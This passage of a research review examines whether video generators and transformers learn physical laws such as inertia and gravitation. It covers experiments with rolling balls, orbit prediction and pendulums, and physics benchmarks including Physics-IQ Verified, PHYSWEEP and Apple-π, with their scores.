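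Kang and colleagues suggest that the second model treats a reversed video as the closest match. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The comparison between the two models is still good evidence, because every mirrored video obeys the law of inertia, and adding such videos should not change the predictions of a model that had learned the law.

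A further set of experiments tested which similarities the models rely on. In one, all the training videos showed either red balls or blue squares. Given three frames of a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square, and it turned a red square into a red ball. It did this in all 1,400 test cases. Every training video had shown an object keeping its shape, but the model relied on the association between colour and shape instead. Comparing other pairs of attributes in the same way gave an order of priority:

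colour > size > velocity > shape

When two attributes conflict, the models tend to keep the one further to the left in the order and change the other. This preference is stronger in some cases than in others. The models often combined size correctly with colour or velocity, and their errors were largest at extreme values. When all the balls were red, so colour could not conflict with another attribute, the predictions stayed accurate.

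Kang and colleagues suspect that the order comes from the training loss, which measures differences in the compressed picture. Changing an object's colour alters nearly all of its pixels, but turning a ball into a square alters only those near the edge. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, which has an empty centre, so changing the shape would also alter many pixels. Colour then did not always take priority, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. This supports the explanation, although they did not measure the differences exactly. The order stayed the same when they used a different compression network.

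These models did more than memorise their training videos, because they predict the positions of new balls almost perfectly within the training range. But unlike a law of motion, what they learned does not separate a ball's motion from its colour and size.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Failure outside the training range is one sign that a model has not learned a law. A model can also predict well and be unable to apply the law to a new question. The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the sun and a planet:

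F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula also applies to falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. The model was given only positions, as pairs of coordinates. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

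The inductive-bias probe, their test of what the model had learned, retrains the model, unlike the probes in earlier experiments. Inductive bias here includes preferences the model acquired in pretraining as well as those built into its design. Under Newton's laws, a planet's state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines its whole future. If the model organises orbits by state, then after a little training on any quantity that depends on state, it should give similar answers for orbits in similar states.

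The test has four steps:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of the positions, velocities and masses.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small number of orbits labelled with this quantity, then record its predictions for other orbits.
3. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities.
4. Check whether orbits in similar states received similar predictions each time, and whether orbits in different states received different ones.

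For two orbits i and j, the measure is

I(i, j) = −average of (mᵢ − mⱼ)²

where mᵢ and mⱼ are a fine-tuned copy's predictions for the two orbits, and the average covers all 100 copies. A value near zero means that the copies nearly always treat the orbits alike. A small dataset is compatible with many functions, so there is no single correct set of predictions. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. Their transformer did badly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

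They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force. A program searched for the formula that best described its predictions of the strength of the force. For one sample of solar systems, the result was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

which does not even contain the distance. Four other samples gave four more formulas, all different and none like Newton's. The same search applied to the oracle's predictions found the correct law every time.

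The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses directly. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a record of positions contains little information about m₁. This missing information may partly explain why the transformer failed to recover the full formula. It would not explain why the formula changed from sample to sample or why distance disappeared from it.

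A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn only as much as they need to make their predictions. Models trained to predict moves were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board. They often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply, attributes much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the transformer and proposes three general changes.

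The first is spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by an unrelated token. As in the arithmetic networks, nothing in the input showed that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the published model had learned only a rough map. The best linear fit to its token representations explained 86 per cent of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A model can hardly work out a force that depends on distance without accurate distances. To fix this, Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

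This creates a new problem because the model uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors build up. Its simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew off into space. To improve stability, the second change added a little random noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from slightly wrong input. With a suitable amount of noise, models that used plain coordinates beat those that used tokens at every dataset size.

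These two changes still did not produce Newton's law. A transformer given up to 100 earlier positions represented the shape of the ellipse. Linear probes explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in quantities such as the ellipse's length and width, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in force. The third change, temporal locality, limited the model to the last two positions. Probes then explained about 99.9 per cent of the variation in force and about 90 per cent of the variation in the ellipse's shape.

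The importance of two positions follows from the mathematics. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt²·a(t)

where a(t) is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. A network that knows only two positions has no orbit to fit an ellipse to, so to predict well it has to supply something close to the acceleration. The probe result is therefore less surprising than it first appears. It shows that the network calculates the force for these orbits, which all have the same sun.

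Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would work far outside its training data, but they did not test this. In their tests, the Keplerian model made more accurate long-range predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. They describe the Keplerian model as a curve-fitter that is "effectively memorizing the training distribution". This seems too harsh, since an ellipse is the exact path of a planet around a single sun and gives correct answers for orbits that the model has not stored. The model has learned structure, though that structure would be little use for predicting how an apple falls.

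### Whether the three changes are hand-coded physics

Smoothness and stability are hardly specific to physics. Plain coordinates would suit any problem in which nearby positions are similar, and training with noise is a general way to make predictions more robust.

Temporal locality is closer to a hand-coded feature. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two, so the choice contains a small piece of physical knowledge. The network would fail in a world where motion depended on a longer history. But nothing in the design specifies that gravity exists, attracts or weakens with the square of the distance. The same network could learn from videos of a world where gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, or pushed planets apart.

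Other researchers have built in much more, to the point of hand-coding physical laws. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 with a network whose design imposed Newton's laws of motion, leaving only the force to learn. By contrast, the reply from Liu and colleagues shows that fairly general choices can decide which of two correct descriptions a network learns. It also shows that accurate prediction alone did not lead the network to learn forces, because when it was given the whole orbit, an ellipse worked better.

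### An objection to the test

Vafa and colleagues' test has also been criticised for damaging what it is meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared the fine-tuned model with a linear probe on the original, frozen one. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range, the probe's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model's estimates. The formula that best described the probe's output contained a 1/r² term and a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass.

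Internò and colleagues trace the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, unlike the original training data, in which mass varied. During fine-tuning, information about speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that changed most. A probe applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model must have computed much of the information that probes found in its neurons.

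This means the transformer probably contained some trace of Newtonian force. It does not refute Vafa and colleagues, who asked whether the model would use such knowledge when it learned a new task. If a probe can detect a representation of force but that representation is lost after a little further training, it is of limited use to someone who wants to adapt the model.

### What narrow training data can show

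The main objection to Kang and colleagues' conclusion is that narrow training does little to push a model towards a general law. Suppose one rule is that a rolling ball keeps its speed, and another is that it keeps its speed but never goes slower than 1 or faster than 4. Both rules fit all 3 million training videos perfectly, so the loss is the same for both. A person would choose the first rule, but a person has seen many other moving objects. Vafa and colleagues point out that every learner has to fill in what its data leave open, and that no way of doing so is best for all possible worlds.

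The objection is strong for the failures at unfamiliar speeds. Those results show that this kind of model has no built-in preference for the law of inertia, but they leave open whether broader experience could teach it. The objection is weaker for the reversed balls and changing shapes, because every training video showed an object that kept its direction or its shape. Vafa and colleagues' transformer was also trained on 10 million different solar systems, so its data were hardly narrow in the same sense.

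Kang and colleagues had a good reason for using controlled data, since a large pretrained model might already have seen videos similar to the test. To check whether pretraining helps, they fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a public model, on constant motion for 300,000 steps. Its error was 0.051 within the training range and 0.908 outside it, worse than the 0.014 and 0.358 of their own 89.5-million-parameter model. They attribute this to the large difference between internet videos and coloured shapes. Such long fine-tuning may also have erased much of what the model had learned before.

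A more recent experiment had the opposite result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six pretrained video generators to simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only small additions. Before this training, none of the generators could produce a normal swing, so they can't simply have recalled one.

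A lamp's effective length determines how quickly it swings, and the training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. The researchers tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres and calculated the length implied by the timing in each generated video. A model that copied the nearest training lamp would have been wrong by 14 to 17 per cent. The best model, Wan, had a median error of at most 6.3 per cent, and the lengths calculated from its videos fell outside the training range in all 36 cases.

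Li and colleagues also tested a subtler effect. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

T ≈ T₀·(1 + θ²/16)

Here T₀ is the time for a very small swing and θ is the widest angle, in radians. At 60 degrees, a swing takes 7.1 per cent longer than at 10 degrees. This effect was barely present in the training data, where only about 1 per cent of the two-second clips contained swings wider than 45 degrees. Five of the six models reproduced it if they were first given two seconds of motion. Only Wan reproduced it from a single still frame, in three of four random seeds.

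Li and colleagues also trained two models without a pretrained generator. On ordinary test cases, their errors were about half as large as Wan's. But their lamps went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of the 36 cases, and when a scene contained three lamps, the models merged them into one in the middle, where every training video had its single lamp. Varied pretraining seems to help with extrapolation even when it does not improve the fit to the training data. This supports the objection to Kang and colleagues, although the new lengths were only about 15 per cent outside the training range, while some of Kang and colleagues' test speeds were 50 per cent above theirs.

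Better data may not be enough for every kind of motion. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained models on videos of five balls bouncing in a box, where each collision affects the ones after it. Models that generated all the frames together were less accurate on longer videos, which contain longer chains of collisions. With a single ball, which never hits another, video length made almost no difference. Generating the video a few frames at a time helped, as did adding layers to the network, but adding denoising steps beyond about 50 did not help consistently.

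Diaz Chao and colleagues explain this by the limited number of calculations a model can perform in sequence. A simulator works out the first collision, uses the result to work out the second, and so on. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of these steps. They prove that repeated denoising by an ideal model adds no further steps when the process has only one possible outcome. Such a model could therefore have learned how two balls collide and still get the tenth collision wrong.

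## Commercial video generators tested on physics

Companies train their video generators on huge and varied collections of footage, so these models might avoid the failures of small models trained only on videos of coloured balls. But researchers cannot choose which cases go into a commercial model's training data, so they can only give the finished model a new scene and measure the video it generates.

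### Predicting how a filmed experiment continues

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes, so the dominoes beyond it should stay upright. Three cameras filmed each experiment for eight seconds. The model receives the first three seconds, or only their last frame if it accepts just an image, and must generate the other five. Most models also receive a description of the scene that does not reveal the outcome.

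A program then marks where the picture changes in the real and the generated video and compares the two. Three of its four measures use intersection over union:

IoU = area where both videos show movement / area where at least one does

The first measure compares only where things move, the second also compares when, and the third compares how much movement there is in each place. The fourth is the mean squared difference between the pixels (MSE). Suppose a ball crosses 100 small squares of the picture in the real video and 100 in the generated one, with 50 in common. Together the two paths cover 150 squares, so the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33.

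A real ball never rolls in exactly the same way twice, so Motamed and colleagues ran every experiment twice and scaled the score to make the match between the two takes equal 100. For location alone, the takes had an average IoU of 0.68, so an IoU of 0.33 is about half of what a model could reasonably achieve.

The best of the first models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given several frames and 20.3 when given one. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8, Pika 1.0 scored 13.0 and OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0. Sora often cut to another camera angle even when prompted not to. The measures penalise such cuts heavily, even though they break no physical law.

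To measure realism, the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each scene and asked it which was generated. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and 86.9 per cent for one version of Google's Lumiere. Sora's videos looked the most real but had the lowest physics score. Across all eight model versions, realism and physical accuracy had no significant correlation, though eight is too few to rule out a fairly strong one. Individual videos show more clearly that a realistic video can be physically wrong. When a burning match was lowered towards a glass of water, Runway's model made a candle appear from nowhere and lit it, though every frame looked realistic.

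### Scores in late 2026

These first scores are now out of date, and the test has changed too. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected both and gave each video its own score:

score = ¼ · (MSE between takes / MSE of the model + sum of the three ratios IoU of the model / IoU between takes)

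Each ratio is capped at 1, and the score is the average over all videos multiplied by 100, so a score of 50 does not mean that a model gets half of the experiments right. When Rädsch and colleagues rescored six models, the order changed considerably, and Alibaba's Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. They warn against comparing scores from the old and new versions.

O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, report scores from the public leaderboard in autumn 2026. These are some of the results for models that start from a single image:

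| Model | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| Wan 2.2, 14B version | 32.2 |
| Wan 2.2, 5B version | 27.7 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

FLUX 3 and Odyssey 3 Pro each scored 54.7 when they generated eight videos per scene and an automatic method picked one. These leading models do much better than many models from 2025, but their videos still match the first take of an experiment far less closely than a second take does. Rädsch and colleagues found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025.

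### Veo 3 and tasks it was not trained for

Google DeepMind has made the strongest case that a video generator can acquire broad abilities without being trained specifically for them. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the company's Veo 3 on 62 tasks, giving it a starting image and a written instruction for each, with no further training. The physical tasks included floating and sinking, burning, air resistance and the bending of light.

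The researchers generated 12 videos per task and judged the results themselves. They took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had the ability, and a rate close to 1 as a sign that it was reliable. The first standard is generous, because a model that succeeds by luck on 5 per cent of attempts has a 46 per cent chance of at least one success in 12.

They also tested seven tasks more systematically, allowing up to ten attempts at each problem. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of mazes on a five-by-five grid, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year earlier. Asked to extract all the animals from a picture and line them up, Veo 3 produced the right number up to 93 per cent of the time, while Veo 2 was around chance. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing the edges in photographs, below the 0.90 of the best specialised system.

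If attempts are independent and a model solves a maze with probability p, it succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If all the mazes are equally hard, Veo 3's result of 78 per cent corresponds to a success rate of about 14 per cent per attempt, and Veo 2's result of 14 per cent corresponds to about 1.5 per cent. Veo 3 was still far better than Veo 2, but it would usually have failed on a single attempt.

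Prompt wording also mattered a great deal. When the task was to complete symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones. Google's service passes each prompt through a language model before it reaches the video model, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that this language model probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot-navigation task from the image alone.

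The maze results are good evidence of an ability beyond making attractive videos. The evidence on physics is weaker, because none of the seven measured tasks tested it. Wiedemer and colleagues left measuring physics to existing benchmarks and relied on selected tasks and their own judgement of the videos. This is more systematic than OpenAI's examples for Sora but similar in kind.

### Asking for a particular strength of gravity

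A falling ball can look natural and still accelerate at the wrong rate. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, therefore asked generators for a given physical value and measured the value in the video. They used three open models, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, all of them older than the current leaders. The procedure was as follows:

1. A program draws a simple scene, such as a disc about to fall, and a prompt describes the physical conditions, for instance gravity on the Moon or on Jupiter.
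2. The generator continues the scene, using several random seeds for each requested value.
3. A tracker follows the object, and a program fits the textbook formula to its path. The curve of a thrown ball, for example, gives the strength of gravity.
4. If the formula fits the path poorly (R² below 0.8), the researchers count the clip as untrackable.

The same measurement had an average error of about 0.3 per cent for ordinary values when applied to videos from a simulator, so the method itself works.

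They then compared two explanations of what a generator might do with an unusual request. One is clamping, a form of case-based generalisation in which the model stops at the nearest familiar value. The other is reversion to a single default:

clamping: measured value = min(θ, θ_edge)

reversion: measured value = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

Here θ is the requested value, θ_edge is the highest familiar one, θ₀ is the default, and α measures how far the model follows the request. Suppose familiar gravity runs from 5 to 15 metres per second squared, and the prompts specify 20 and 25. A clamping model shows 15 both times, a model that reverts completely to Earth's gravity shows 9.8 both times, and an accurate model shows 20 and 25. To choose between the explanations, the researchers left out each requested value in turn, fitted the formula to the others, and checked whether it predicted the result for the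 one left out.

Neither formula did so in any of the eight combinations of model and task with enough usable clips. In most of them, the random seed determined the result. With one seed, CogVideoX showed gravity of about 11.4 for every requested value from 5 to 15. With another, it showed about 7.1. The average of the two, 9.25, would have looked close to Earth's gravity, although neither seed produced it.

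The next table gives the results for the three tasks the researchers could measure from the short clips. A slope of 1 means the video matches the request exactly, and a slope of 0 means the request has no effect on it. The last column gives the fraction of the variation that comes from the seed.

| Model and task | Trackable clips | Slope | Effect of seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video, thrown ball | 20% | −0.015 | 0.995 |
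| LTX-Video, sliding object | 35% | Too uncertain | 0.511 |
| LTX-Video, bouncing ball | 5% | – | 0.985 |
| CogVideoX, thrown ball | 80% | 0.070 | 0.919 |
| CogVideoX, sliding object | 0% | – | – |
| CogVideoX, bouncing ball | 5% | – | 0.997 |
| DynamiCrafter, thrown ball | 64% | −0.025 | 0.343 |
| DynamiCrafter, sliding object | 80% | Too uncertain | 0.176 |
| DynamiCrafter, bouncing ball | 25% | – | 0.997 |

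In the trackable clips from CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter, a bouncing ball returned to nearly its full height no matter how bouncy it was supposed to be. LTX-Video often left the disc hanging near its starting point, even when the prompt described violent acceleration.

The failure may lie partly in following instructions rather than in physics. A ball that always accelerates at 11.4 follows a consistent law, but not the one in the prompt, and image generators also fail to match a requested size. The wording of prompts was not the only problem, though, because when Khanbayov and Kurban gave DynamiCrafter two frames from the true motion, the balls hardly fell, regardless of the strength of gravity.

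The flat, artificial scenes probably made the task harder. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a study by Thozhiyoor and colleagues in which objects in more realistic scenes do fall, but generally more slowly than they would on Earth. The results do not rule out generators learning such a quantity, since Wan learned how a lamp's length affects its swing.

Khanbayov and Kurban also had a language model rate 630 clips for physical plausibility on a scale of 1 to 5. Its ratings had almost no relation to how well the motion fitted a physical law. It gave 5 to a clip that dissolved into noise and 1 to a clean fall. They tested only one small model with one prompt, but the result is a good reason to distrust benchmarks that rely entirely on such ratings.

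### Single laws, sequences of laws and real scenes

*Apple-π* (2026) combines ratings by a language model with comparisons against calculated motion. It contains 400 mechanics cases, 243 simulated and 157 real. The first frame of each is labelled with the relevant numbers, such as a mass beside a ball. The video generator must first reproduce the numbers and isolate the objects, then choose the right formula and show where the objects will be at a given moment, and finally generate the whole motion.

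Some cases involve one law and others a sequence. For example, a ball may roll down a slope and then fly through the air, so that any error in its speed at the bottom carries over into the flight. These are the scores of the five video models on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Gravity | Collisions | Newton's first law | Several laws | Simulated | Real | Whole motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
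| Seedance 2.0 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.389 | 0.487 | 0.459 | 0.315 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.347 | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.352 | 0.201 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.288 | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.270 | 0.160 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.245 | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.200 | 0.310 | 0.224 | 0.149 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.272 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.146 | 0.155 |

Every model did worse on sequences than it did on average on the three single laws. The difference was about 0.1 for Seedance 2.0, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.2, but less than 0.01 for VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training on visual reasoning. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether models have particular trouble passing a result from one law to the next.

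The last column is the most relevant to whether a model can simulate physics, because the others average over all the stages, including one where the model has to write a formula on the screen. Wan 2.2 scored 0.009 on that stage, which may mean only that it cannot draw legible symbols. Even on whole motions, the best video model scored only 0.315. Two image models, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, scored about 0.41 by drawing separate frames. They are better at interpreting the written numbers, although drawing a series of still pictures is not quite the same task as generating a video.

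All five video models did better on simulated scenes than on real ones. The comparison doesn't show why, because the simulated and real scenes are of different experiments. Simulated scenes are visually simpler, and the models may also have trained on simulator footage.

### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

The companies behind Sora, Veo and Seedance do not publish their training data. Wiedemer and colleagues write that nobody trained Veo 3 for their tasks, but researchers outside Google cannot search its training videos for mazes or floating objects. Motamed and colleagues regard their unusual experiments as out-of-distribution, which is plausible but impossible to check for a closed model. Their recordings have been freely available since 2025, so later models may have been trained on them.

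Simulator footage raises a different problem, because a physics engine calculates the motion in it. A generator trained on such footage still learns from data, but some of its knowledge comes indirectly from hand-coded physics. Its success therefore does not show that a model can discover the same regularities by watching the natural world. V-JEPA's results on impossible events are clearer evidence on that point, because its training videos are known and the researchers could vary them.

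Simulators may be an excellent source of training data, so developers don't necessarily need to avoid them. They could state what share of the data came from simulators and compare models trained with and without it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how a closed model acquired the abilities that its high score demonstrates.

### Physics added after pretraining

Some systems get further help with physics once pretraining is over. The additions take several forms:

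- **Rewards.** Khanbayov and Kurban describe work by Le and colleagues, who measure how objects fall in generated videos and use the result as a reward in further training.
- **Selection.** *GEOPHYS* (2026) uses an outside checker to choose the most plausible of several videos. The leaderboard lists 33.7 for the generator Magi-1 with this checker, compared with 30.2 without it.
- **Simulators.** PhysGen works out the motion of rigid objects with a physics simulator, then uses a diffusion model to draw the result.
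- **Forecasts from another model.** *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) adds slots to a generator that hold a forecast from a V-JEPA-type model, then trains the generator further on physics, web, simulation and robot videos. The score of Cosmos 3 Nano rose from 37.3 to 43.6.

With this method, the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos Nano overtook the 64-billion-parameter Super, at 42.7. The smaller Wan 2.2 gained only 1.5 points, so the method does not help every model equally.

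O'Mahony and colleagues went further without changing the generator. In their system, a language model plans what will happen in the next five seconds, an image editor draws the important moments one after another, and Wan 2.2 only fills in the movement between these keyframes. This raised the score of Wan 2.2's 14-billion-parameter version from 32.2 to 55.0, above every unassisted model on the leaderboard. The language model contributed much of the physical reasoning, and some of its knowledge presumably came from text rather than video. It still made mistakes, in one case treating a visibly unbalanced stack of blocks as stable. Balls also sometimes rolled along curved paths between keyframes.

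In another test, O'Mahony and colleagues gave the smaller version of Wan 2.2 up to six frames from the real recording, and its score rose from 27.7 to 67.4. The real frames improve the score directly as well as guiding the motion, but the size of the gain suggests that such generators have more trouble predicting what will happen than drawing it.

Users of a closed video service often cannot tell whether it rewrites prompts, selects among several attempts or was trained with physics-based rewards. Its score on a physics test therefore does not reliably measure what the generator learned from video.

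### Whether the improvement was sudden

The Physics-IQ Verified scores are spread fairly evenly between about 25 and 51. The largest gap between unassisted models is around seven points, from Cosmos 3 Super to Odyssey 3 Pro. The models do not split into one group near zero and another far above it, as they do for many emergent abilities. SourcePulse's *physics-IQ-benchmark by google-deepmind* reports that the best score on the original version of the test rose from 29.5 to 62.6, but two scores are too few to tell whether the rise was gradual.

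Comparisons within one family come closer to isolating the effect of size. Going from 5 to 14 billion parameters raised Wan 2.2's score by 4.5 points, and going from 16 to 64 billion raised Cosmos 3's by 5.4. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports a larger gain from a more detailed prompt, which raised Cosmos 3 Nano from 30.2 to 37.3. When the two Cosmos models saw three seconds of video instead of one frame, the larger one's lead shrank to 1.6 points. These results suggest modest gains from size, though two sizes per family are too few to rule out a jump at other sizes.

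Veo's maze results look much more like a jump, rising from 14 to 78 per cent in one product generation. But as with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the two products may differ in more than size, and allowing ten attempts magnifies differences between low per-attempt success rates.

An average over 198 videos can hide sudden changes, just as the average loss of a language model can. Rädsch and colleagues introduced separate scores for each video, which make it possible to look for these changes. Looking for grokking would also require training checkpoints, which only the developers have for closed models.
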